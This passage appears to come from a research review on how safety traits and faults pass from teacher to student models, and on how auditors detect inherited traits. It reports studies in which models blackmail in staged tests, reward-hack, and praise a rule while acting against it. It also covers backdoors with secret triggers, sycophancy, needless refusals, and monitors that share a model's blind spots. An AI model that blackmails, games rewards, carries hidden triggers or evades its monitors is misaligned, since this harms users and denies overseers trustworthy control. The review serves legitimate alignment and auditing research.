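The team compared models trained with and without each kind of data on four tests. The tests differ from the training chats, which were single requests for advice on difficult situations. In one test, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client who tries to get the therapist to confirm delusions. Two others give the model tools and a reason to misbehave, such as a performance target or a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, an auditing model tries over five turns to make the model violate a listed trait.

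The synthetic chats improved results on all four tests, with gains the team calls mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chats. Scores for ordinary conversation and coding hardly changed. The team also tried preference training, which favored answers written with the trait prompt over answers written without it. This sometimes worked slightly better than SFT but was harder to keep stable, and the team doesn't recommend it.

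The gains in the tests with tools are the most convincing, because the student can't have copied them from advice chats. But the synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and some early models got worse at using tools. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that can't send an email can look like one that declines to. The auditing test is less independent than the others because the team used it to improve its method.

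### Habits that come with the trait

An early version of the data taught "appropriate agency" through examples in which the assistant asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the student learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Bayes' rule explains the mistake. Compare the hypotheses "always ask" and "ask when the request is unclear":

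posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | always ask) / P(data | ask when unclear).

If every request in the data is unclear, both hypotheses fit it equally well and the last fraction is 1, so the student can't learn when not to ask. Ordinary chats with plain answers supply the missing examples, and the team found that mixing in Gemini's usual SFT data prevented many such problems.

The team also built a tool that uses a language model to look for recurring features in batches of examples, then counts how often each one occurs across the whole dataset. Opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise and opening with emotional validation each appeared in more than 20% of the chats. Removing the chats that opened with a verdict lowered the share of the student's answers that did so from 52% to 41%. Removing those that opened with validation lowered the share of answers with that opening from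 26% to 20%. Neither change made much difference to how often the model confirmed delusions, so the safety test alone would not have revealed these habits.

### Knowing the traits and acting on them

Google DeepMind's first document-trained models could list the desired values before they reliably acted on them. A commenter on the post worried that this gap could persist, with a model still telling nice stories about itself while it hacks its monitoring. The commenter asked for a test that combines training on such stories with intensive reinforcement learning towards goals.

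In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained Claude models on documents about the company's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate in a staged test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But this stage used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the documents, so it was a weak test of whether the trait lasts.

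OpenAI ran a harsher test in March 2026, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, a second on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using maths, coding and question-answering tasks but no safety training. The first two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but the average scores of all three on tests with tools were statistically indistinguishable. The copy trained on aligned examples blackmailed less than the one trained on misaligned examples, which fits Anthropic's result, but it did worse on a test of concern for human well-being.

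The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results don't show which difference mattered. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, controlled both. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, either by the rules of a fictional Charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model read 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter and then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, it followed the Charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the Charter cut this to 13%.

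The size of the drop is less surprising in Bayesian terms. Only the 164 conflicting decisions carried information about the motive; the other 98% carried none. If each conflicting decision were ten times as probable under the profit motive, six would be enough to cancel prior odds of a million to one in favour of the Charter. This calculation is only a rough guide, since a model trained on documents about profit changed less under the reverse treatment, from 92% to 46%. Still, documents that work by shifting a prior should matter most where later examples leave the motive unclear.

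After the Charter model switched to profit, it still discussed and endorsed the Charter in conversation about as much as before. Some models trained by reinforcement learning quoted Charter phrases in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This is close to what the commenter feared, though the setting was simple and most conditions had only one training run. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another failure. The study used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as compatible with good behaviour, but they did not prevent a Llama model from becoming misaligned more broadly after it learned to reward-hack.

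Another objection is that the documents could do harm. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model will recognise them as fabricated and come to mistrust its developers. A reply to the post proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic, and cites earlier work in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference. That work doesn't show what more capable models will infer, but telling the model would at least remove the deception that is supposed to cause the mistrust.

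### Starting from a teacher that has the trait

A teacher model that already has a trait can demonstrate it in thousands of answers, while documents can only describe it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests that this makes a trait easier to pass on, but that is an inference from faults that passed to students through a teacher's answers. The team has not trained a good trait into one Gemini model with reinforcement learning and then measured it in the next. But the experiment with technical questions, which used a harm-avoiding teacher, shows that a useful disposition can also pass through ordinary answers.

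Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show that the teacher's good conduct may not be enough. They had Claude respond to about 10,000 situations that tempted it to misbehave, and kept only the responses in which it resisted. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its misalignment rate on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the teacher's system prompt encouraged it to think about ethics and rules, training on the resulting responses lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant resisted temptation in both datasets, but explained its reasons more fully in the second.

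The most efficient dataset contained advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%. Achieving the same improvement with examples resembling the test took 85 million tokens. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Developers who want to pass on good judgement therefore have to make sure the training text demonstrates it, and can't assume that everything a well-behaved teacher model writes will do so.

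### Refusal and confidence after distillation

Most developers distil a model to pass on its skills and hope that its safety transfers too. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested how distillation affects refusal. Their students were small assistants that already refused many harmful requests, and each learned from a larger teacher in the same model family. The students trained on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Half of the training signal came from Dolly's reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities.

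They varied whether the teacher and student saw the *chat template*, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. All students had the template during testing. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Chat template during distillation | Llama student, HarmBench | Gemma student, SORRY-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
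| Neither model | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Teacher only | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Student only | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Both models | 39.8% | 51.4% |

The damage was worst when both the teacher and the student had the template, which is also the normal way to distil a chatbot. The template did little harm when only the student had it, so the results don't quite support Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's template is the main cause.

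The teacher did not always cause the loss of safety. With the chat template, a Gemma student trained only on Dolly's reference answers ended at 53.2%, slightly worse than the distilled student. The Llama student ended at 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one, so in that case the teacher's probabilities increased the loss of safety. The teacher need not be unsafe in either case, because harmless instructions give it almost no occasion to demonstrate refusal.

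Results for reasoning models are less dramatic. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the models they started from. Average accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.2% to 74.0% after distillation, and further safety training raised it to 83.1%. This small loss doesn't contradict the larger ones for refusal, because a model can recognise a risk and still contribute to it.

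The closest measurements for honesty are of *calibration*, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher gave its chosen answers an average probability of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A second student learned instead from the probabilities of a small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activations, and it was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank so much with the new labels that the first student must have learned much of its overconfidence from the teacher's outputs.

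Calibration is only one part of honesty, and it is harder to pass on to a student that acts through tools. Such a student makes mistakes that its teacher would not, and these lead it into situations where the teacher's level of confidence is no longer appropriate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested.

### Why a wanted trait can fade while a fault persists

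A student model can pick up its teacher's overconfident tone almost completely but little of its caution, because overconfidence can show in nearly every answer, whereas refusals appear only when someone asks for something harmful. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 calls for a refusal, so that a set of 10,000 answers contains ten refusals. If the student's own default counts as much as 100 examples, as in the earlier calculation, the student closes 10/110, or 9%, of the gap to its teacher's refusal habit. For a tone that appears in every answer, it closes 10,000/10,100, or 99%, of the gap.

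When the data doesn't cover a situation, the student's prior matters more. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's blackmail to such a gap. Its safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so they think that in a dramatic scenario with an email account, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Students with different priors can also respond differently to the same teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students' safety depended on the teacher, but not simply on the teacher's size or ability, and the researchers attribute some of the remaining unsafe behaviour to the students' base models.

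Later training can weaken the traits a student inherited. Training for correct code, for example, rewards caution only where it improves the code, and it may not penalize a confident tone. The loss probably varies by company. Gemini's safety scores barely changed between SFT and the finished model, but a commenter on Google DeepMind's post about these results suggested the reason might simply be that the company's reinforcement learning for safety is weak.

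Developers can sometimes pass on a useful trait without its excessive form by choosing where the student imitates the teacher. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher made so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Students trained by on-policy distillation on only part of the output took on the teacher's safety but not its needless refusals.

### The case for reusing an aligned teacher

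The main benefit is consistency. If one model writes the training answers for a whole product line, users should find similar judgement in each product, and the developer doesn't have to settle every difficult case again. The approach also saves time and money. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks on synthetic documents without a positive result, and developers training a successor can reuse both the answers and what the team learned. The team recommends saving the most expensive models for criticism and rewriting, the steps that seemed to matter most. A developer can also choose the teacher model for its behaviour instead of its ability. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the relevant tests.

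Anthropic could make that choice only because it had a test for the fault. A teacher model's undetected faults enter the training data along with its good traits, and a judge model related to the teacher may not detect them. Anthropic tried selecting responses with the preference model it used in reinforcement learning, and this worked even worse than selecting those in which Claude had resisted temptation. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging the right behaviour in such situations.

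Distillation might amplify even a teacher's rare failures. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, against which only 3.1% of attacks succeeded, and the students became less safe. The researchers suspect amplification, but they also point out that harmless fine-tuning data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't establish that amplification was the cause.

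The stronger objection is that several successors of one teacher may make the same errors. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the decision to refuse some requests could depend on the first sentence of its reasoning. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen model distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was not distilled from R1, the decision developed more gradually.

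Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. If each of two models misses a share p of dangerous requests and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model misses 5% of the requests (p = 5%), both miss 0.25% of them when their errors are independent and 2.6% when the correlation ρ is 0.5. With that correlation, the second model catches only about half of what the first one misses, instead of 95%. Nobody has measured ρ for successive models in a commercial lineage, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But a developer who uses the same teacher for a model and its monitor can't treat their agreement as independent evidence.

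A student can also write its own safety data, as in *ThinkSafe* (2026), which cut Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful responses from 19.6% to 4.5%. On an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ThinkSafe barely changed reasoning accuracy, from 67.7% to 67.6%, while SafeChain, which uses DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers, lowered it to 64.1%. STAR-1 made the same model safer than ThinkSafe did, with 13.6% harmful responses against 19.1%, but lowered its reasoning accuracy to 64.5%. Training on self-written data avoids passing on another teacher's faults, but it can still reinforce the student's own.

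## Audit studies: detecting an inherited trait and tracing its source

Anthropic could avoid a badly behaved teacher because it already had a test for the fault. Auditors of a newly distilled model often have no such test, since nobody has suspected the trait yet. Once they find a trait, they usually need different methods to trace it to a model or dataset. For example, auditors can find that a model denies facts about China by questioning it, but still not know which teacher it learned this from. A complete list of its teachers wouldn't tell them which traits it inherited.

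### Finding a trait that nobody has named

Reading training data made up of lists of numbers doesn't reveal the teacher's bias, and examining a model's internal state as it processes the lists helps little more. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares 512 lists from a biased teacher with 512 neutral ones. The base model's average activations on the two sets did not indicate the teacher's favourite animal. The gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the weights, partly revealed it in some models, but only when the bias came from a steering vector rather than a prompt.

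Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare the weight changes that several datasets from one teacher cause. Their method, STIFLE, relies on a difference between traits and skills. A teacher that loves owls should leave much the same faint mark on everything it writes, whereas code and news summaries call for different skills. The method has four steps:

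1. Have the teacher write datasets for several different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset j, and record the change in its weights, Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ_base.
3. Compute the average change, Δ̄, and the scatter matrix S, which describes how much the changes vary between datasets in each direction.
4. Compute û = S⁻¹Δ̄ and scale it to length 1.

If directions vary independently, the last step divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets shift the base model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 toward a trait, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 toward a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly toward the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, and dividing the averages by them gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so û points almost entirely toward the trait.

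Egan and colleagues prove a general version. They define the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its average. If the inconsistency is at most ρ₁ for the trait and at least ρ₂ for every shared skill, then at most about (ρ₁/ρ₂)² of û's squared length lies outside the trait direction. The proof also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait, so datasets that use a skill more don't carry more of the trait.

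They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt with a favourite animal and had it write data for ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals, maths solutions and news summaries. They estimated û from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weights of the student trained on the tenth. In every task they evaluated, subtracting û at some strength removed the preference without reducing performance on the task, which is good evidence that û had captured the preference.

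An auditor still has to find out what û means. Egan and colleagues did this by subtracting roughly five to eight times the normal amount of it, which made the model mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. Subtracting that much pushes the model several times as far in the opposite direction, yet the model talked about the animal rather than avoiding it. The test may therefore identify the subject of a trait without showing whether the teacher liked or disliked that subject.

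STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. It also can't distinguish a dangerous disposition from any other consistent habit, such as giving short answers. The experiments suited the method because one system prompt created the trait for all ten tasks. With nine datasets, the proof covers at most seven independent directions of shared skill, and production training may well involve more.

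Egan and colleagues argue that missing an inconsistent trait is mostly harmless, since students don't reliably inherit such traits. That may be true of favourite animals, but a tendency to blackmail can do harm even if it appears only in the rare situations that offer an opportunity. Egan and colleagues suggest further work on traits with a trigger, such as backdoors.

### Putting a hidden effect into words

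Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a sentence that explains the data. Suppose a hidden system prompt s\* gave the teacher its trait. If the same model now reads some other prompt s, its expected error in predicting the teacher's answers is

L(s) = constant + average KL divergence between its answers under s\* and under s.

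The divergence is zero for the original prompt, so no other prompt can fit the data better, and under mild conditions none fits equally well. Since nobody can try every possible prompt, the method, SALVE, approximates the search:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them to predict the data while the model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it translates the vectors into sentences.
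3. Build the text one sentence at a time, keeping the four partial prompts that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number lists for each of four animals. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. On data from a teacher model with a preference for cats, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also translates trained vectors named the right animal in seven runs. Seven other methods never did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and proposed prompts. SALVE's prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in prediction error between Qwen's default prompt and the original prompt.

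SALVE also identified the animal in data that hardly affected students under the standard training recipe, as with two Llama models. The data did carry the preference, since those students acquired it when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt or trained only their input embeddings. So a developer who tests one student and finds nothing can't assume the data is safe for another.

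When the researchers mixed the lists with neutral numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the concentration at which students began to prefer it. It did much worse when a steering vector had created the teacher's bias. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but discarded it for a more generic one that predicted the data better. This could be a serious problem with ordinary training data, where a prompt about format or subject may predict the data far better than one about a faint trait.

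Hu and colleagues ran a harder test on real preference data. They used the logit-linear selection described earlier to choose 25,000 pairs of answers, out of 740,000, that would pass on either sycophancy or misalignment. Another language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the trained model would change. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt that usually led to a correct guess among the five. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never led to one.

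Details in the recovered texts can be misleading. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, but also a warning about being judgemental about carbs. The selection prompt had nothing about food in it, so an auditor should treat a recovered prompt as a hypothesis to test on a trained student.

### How a test for one trait misses a related one

Once auditors have a hypothesis, they may test for it too narrowly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with one favourite colour, city or animal out of 30, and measured the effect on all 30. Each entry in their *trait-transfer matrix* is

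SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [probability of answer z′ after training / probability before].

Here z is the teacher's trait and z′ is any answer the student might give. For example, data from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" by more than "emerald".

Suppose training raises the probability of "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.3% and that of "green" from 2% to 8%. The gains are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 4 ≈ 1.39. An auditor who samples 100 answers and counts only "emerald" will probably see none, although the student has clearly changed. (These numbers are invented.)

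In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 cases, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, gained more. If the ranking were random, at least one of the 29 alternatives would gain more than the teacher's trait about 97% of the time, so training did favour that trait, but not reliably enough to justify testing for it alone.

The same pattern appears in Dong and colleagues' study, where students came to favour lions when the teacher favoured tigers. Zhao and Zhong also found that students' behaviour shifted broadly at first and more specifically as training continued, so the risk of testing for the wrong related trait may be greatest after brief training.

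An auditor who suspects a particular teacher trait can partly predict which neighbours to test. Zhao and Zhong measured how the teacher's instruction changed its activations, then added the same change to the untrained student's activations. In twelve settings with Qwen2.5, the resulting shifts in the student's answers correlated with the matrix, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.81. Scores based on numbers entangled with each answer were much worse predictors.

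The matrix can't reveal a trait outside the auditor's list. All these experiments also used a teacher and student from the same checkpoint. It is unclear which traits count as neighbours of a harmful disposition. A teacher inclined to blackmail might produce a student that threatens people, flatters them or merely takes fictional scenarios too seriously. An auditor's questions can also miss a preference that shows only under one system prompt, as happened in the ten-generation owl chains.

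### Where the signal is inside the model

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* shows that the same audit can succeed with one trait and fail with another in the same kind of model. The result depends on whether the trait passes through the geometry of the model's vocabulary or through computation in its earlier layers.

The vocabulary experiments trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities but removed a target word, such as a brand name, from the training signal. On new text, the students still gave the brand an average probability of 0.40, because related words carried the preference. An auditor can easily find the preference afterwards by comparing the student's probabilities on neutral text with those of students trained without the trait, and looking for the word with the most unusual rise.

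The scan ranked the hidden word in the top five for all 32 students from each of two model families. Its AUROC was 0.999 in one family and 0.996 in the other. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen student with the trait scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scan requires clean students for comparison, but not access to the teacher or a guess about the word.

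In the sycophancy test, the teacher agreed with users' claims whether or not they were true, and the training signal excluded words of agreement and correction. The students still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, measured as the extra agreement with false claims compared with true ones. The scan detected that such a student was unusual, but no single word accounted for the anomaly, and suppressing the words the scan flagged left the sycophancy unchanged.

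A harmless imitation of a backdoor was even harder to find. The student refused restricted requests unless a secret trigger was present. A search for a prompt that would make it comply without the trigger was less successful on the backdoored Gemma model than on clean ones, which made the backdoored model look safer. The backdoored Qwen model looked no different from clean ones.

The models were small, the sycophancy measurements used only about 20 facts, and the search used only one way of provoking compliance. The prompts also contained the claims or triggers that the behaviour depends on, so the data was more closely related to the trait than number lists are. Still, the results show that success in finding favourite words is a poor guide to whether a search will find conditional behaviour. Egan and colleagues' method doesn't depend on finding a telltale word, but they tested it only on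 traits involving animals.

Checking before training would take less work than scanning afterwards. One check, suggested by the theorem on shared starting weights, is to measure whether the student's first training step points in the same direction as the teacher's earlier change in weights. In a small digit classifier, this measure predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. For word preferences, the AUROC was 0.94 in Pythia but 0.49 in Qwen, no better than guessing. A developer who calibrated the check on the digit classifier and then used it on Qwen would have been falsely reassured.

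### Why removing examples seldom identifies the source

Tracing a known trait to its training data sounds easier than discovering an unknown one. Attribution methods typically rank training examples by an estimate of their influence,

influence(z) = g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q),

where g(z) is the gradient for training example z, g(q) is the gradient for an answer that shows the trait, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The score estimates how much the trait would change if example z counted slightly more.

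Such scores are of little use when any large part of the data would produce the trait. In the earlier calculation, where the student's default counted as much as 100 examples, training on 10,000 answers that all showed a trait closed 99% of the gap to the teacher. Removing ten of those answers would make almost no difference. Training on half of them would still close 98% of the gap, and training on a tenth would close 91%. Each answer's score is therefore close to zero, although together the answers cause the trait. An auditor who removes a few, retrains the model and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the dataset is not the source.

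The signal is sometimes less evenly spread. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested attribution on number lists with three models and three animals for each. For a Qwen student whose teacher had a bias toward dogs, training on the top-ranked 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on all of them. When the researchers ranked whole lists instead, they needed the top-ranked 30% for the full effect. They suggest that the few tokens carrying the signal are scattered over many lists, so averaging the scores within each list hides them.

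The same method separated the data for elephants less well. To compare settings, Weckbecker and colleagues ranked the data with an attribution method and trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. They then divided the difference in how strongly the two students showed the trait by the effect of training on all the data. The best attribution method scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every setting when it ranked tokens. When it ranked whole lists, three of the nine results were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for which settings worked.

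Comparing the lists with those of teachers with a preference for other animals generally located the signal better, but an outside auditor rarely has such teachers. All these methods also require someone to name the trait first. Finding the responsible tokens doesn't identify the model that wrote them or show where that model got the trait.

Google DeepMind's post-training diffing showed that, for traits that pass through ordinary answers, replacing large groups of answers works better than deleting examples. A result from image generators also supports working with groups. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) studied student models that had seen only the teacher's output. It reports that tests for whether a model had trained on a particular picture dropped to near chance after a single distillation, but a statistical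 trace of the whole collection survived.

### Watermarks that survive training

Developers can mark a teacher's text in advance so that students trained on it can be traced to that teacher. In a common type of *watermark*, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each position, and the generator slightly favours one half. The text looks ordinary, but anyone with the key can count how often its words come from the favoured half.

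Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that fine-tuning on such text leaves detectable traces of the watermark in the student. The test rests on simple statistics. Without a watermark, about half of the words should come from the favoured half. If T is the number of suitable words and G the number from the favoured half, then

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2).

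With 5,200 favoured words out of 10,000, z = 200/50 = 4. Chance alone would produce an excess this large about three times in 100,000. A tilt too small for a reader to notice can therefore be strong evidence if the auditor has enough text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that marking as little as 5% of the training text was enough to push the probability of getting such a result by chance below one in 100,000.

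Sander and colleagues found detection difficult in the most realistic scenarios when the text had no watermark. The method therefore can't help with models that have already trained on unmarked text. It also requires the watermark key, so only someone who has the key can run the test.

A student model can also lose the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reported that students could learn to produce watermarked text themselves but lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. In a long lineage, a trait might outlast the watermark or disappear before it. Finding the watermark shows that a student trained on watermarked text and could have inherited a trait from it, but doesn't show that a particular trait came from there.

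### Testing whether one model learned from another

Without a watermark, auditors can look for a teacher's style in a student's probabilities. The obvious test is to see which candidate's text the student finds most predictable, but this favours whichever candidate writes the simplest text. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier checkpoint or a related model that had less contact with the teacher:

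score = (reference model's error on the candidate's text) − (student's error on the same text).

Suppose the student's average error per token is 1.2 on candidate A's answers and 0.8 on candidate B's, while the reference model's errors are 1.5 and 0.85. The student improves on the reference model by 0.3 for A and only 0.05 for B, so A is the more likely teacher, even though the student's error is lower on B's answers.

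Rawat and colleagues distilled students from three known teachers and kept the 19 whose performance had improved. The corrected score identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students, and chance could not plausibly explain any of these results. With uncorrected probabilities, the method never identified Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B when either was the teacher, and it identified Llama 3.3 70B only 29% of the time.

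When Rawat and colleagues applied the test to commercial models, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ-32B, one of the models that had written answers for Olmo. This is evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that Qwen's developers trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, because a third model could have influenced both. Rawat and colleagues warn that candidate teachers may have learned from one another. Their controlled tests covered one teacher, whose text the student saw in its last stage of training. They leave chains and mixtures of teachers for later work.

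Other tests rely on different evidence:

- Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, used only the models' text. Overlap in wording was unreliable, but students copied their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. The auditor still has to supply a list of possible teachers.
- *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that uses the student's weights but needs neither the teacher's weights nor the training data. The models it tested include image generators.
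- *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) describes a comparison of probabilities at individual steps of a student's reasoning. It could identify the true teacher to some extent, but working out which of several teachers had contributed what remained a task for future work.

These tests detect traits inherited through training data, so they can miss a trait that a model inherits by starting from its predecessor's weights. Even a certain match with one teacher doesn't show which traits came from it, because a student may have got its prose style from that teacher and its political views from another, or from the web.

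### Recognising machine-written text in a corpus

A trait can also reach a new base model through web pages that earlier models wrote. No list of teachers covers these pages, so the developer first has to estimate how much machine-written text a corpus contains. Myakala and colleagues built SynthSentry to do this without knowing which models wrote it. For each document, the program measures:

- how varied the vocabulary is
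- how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

Machine-written text tends to have fewer rare sequences and to cause less disagreement. The program averages the measurements for a whole corpus, leaving out the most extreme documents, and compares the resulting vector f with text from before chatbots were common:

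s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)],

where μ is the average for the older text and Σ describes how its measurements vary together. A high score means that the corpus differs from human writing in ways that normal variation doesn't explain.

The score ranked corpora by their share of synthetic text, and did so almost as accurately for model families that had not been used to set up the method. Laws, clinical notes and computer code are repetitive even when people write them, so Myakala and colleagues set separate thresholds for each field. A simple threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended, but a better statistical procedure brought the rate close to the target.

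All the tests were small, and the synthetic text came from a single generation or from handwritten templates, so the tests can't show whether the program could distinguish a first-generation corpus from a fifth-generation one. The score also doesn't identify the writer. In the example of the "see your doctor" habit, a developer might learn from the score that health forums contain machine-written pages, but not that Model A wrote them or that they carry the habit.

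### What developers must disclose, and what outsiders still can't learn

Public documents could supply some of the missing history. The European Commission's template for the training summaries that the European Union requires has a heading for synthetic data and the models that generated it. OpenAI mentions GPT-5.4 under that heading, which lets an auditor identify one step in a lineage, but Anthropic mentions unreleased models, and an auditor can't tell from that what they were like.

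To trace a lineage further back, an auditor moves from one model's summary to the next. In the invented example, Model C's summary lists Model B as a source of synthetic data, and B's summary lists Model A. The auditor can go no further when a teacher is an internal model without its own summary. This method also misses A's answers on health forums, because they reach C as ordinary web pages.

The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have published omit the share of synthetic text and the answers that teacher models wrote. An auditor can't learn from these summaries which teacher wrote the answers about medicine, what its system prompt contained, which rollouts a filter removed, or what preferences the models that judged rollouts had.

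The audit methods need much more than a summary:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STIFLE (Egan and colleagues) | Several datasets from one teacher; the base model's weights | A direction in the weights, still to be interpreted |
| SALVE (Hu and colleagues) | The training data; the weights of a suitable model | A written guess at the trait |
| Trait-transfer matrix (Zhao and Zhong) | Answer probabilities before and after training; a list of traits | The gain for each trait on the list |
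| Word scan (*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*) | The student's token probabilities; clean students for comparison | Words that have become unusually likely |
| Attribution (Weckbecker and colleagues) | The training data; the trained model's weights; a named trait | A ranking of examples or tokens |
| Watermark test (Sander and colleagues) | The secret key; access to the student | Evidence of training on marked text |
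| Comparison with a reference (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the student and a reference model; text from possible teachers | The most likely teacher on the list |
| Sentence patterns (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Text from the student and possible teachers | The most likely teacher on the list |
| SynthSentry (Myakala and colleagues) | The corpus; older human text | A score for synthetic text |

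Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a commercial model and read its answers. They can compare sentence patterns and test for traits they have thought of, but they can't use most of the other methods. They can do more with open models, especially if the developer also publishes the training data and an earlier checkpoint.

A company could make better audits possible without publishing its weights by letting an auditor obtain token probabilities from a model and its predecessor. Those probabilities are enough for Rawat and colleagues' test if the predecessor is a suitable reference. To find an unknown trait, the auditor would also need the teacher's answers and permission to train on them.

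## Ways of stopping or correcting inheritance

Some remedies follow from the earlier experiments. A developer can choose a base model for the student that is unrelated to the teacher's, replace the teacher's answers on the prompts that matter most, or keep adding fresh text that earlier models in the lineage haven't influenced. But they may have only one good base model, may not know which prompts matter, and may be unable to tell human text from synthetic. The remaining options are to rewrite the teacher's text, correct the teacher's errors, constrain the student's training, or repair the student afterwards.

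### Paraphrasing the teacher's text

If a teacher's choice of words carries a trait, rewording its answers should remove the trait and keep the content, but the result depends on which model does the rewording. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a preference, such as a liking for dolphins, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences several times each. They filtered the paraphrases by keyword and with two judging models. A student that started as the same model and was trained on the paraphrases still picked up some of the preferences. Transfer was strong for two of the five preferences (dolphins and eagles), weak for two and absent for one. For dolphins and eagles, it persisted even when the sentences contradicted the preference.

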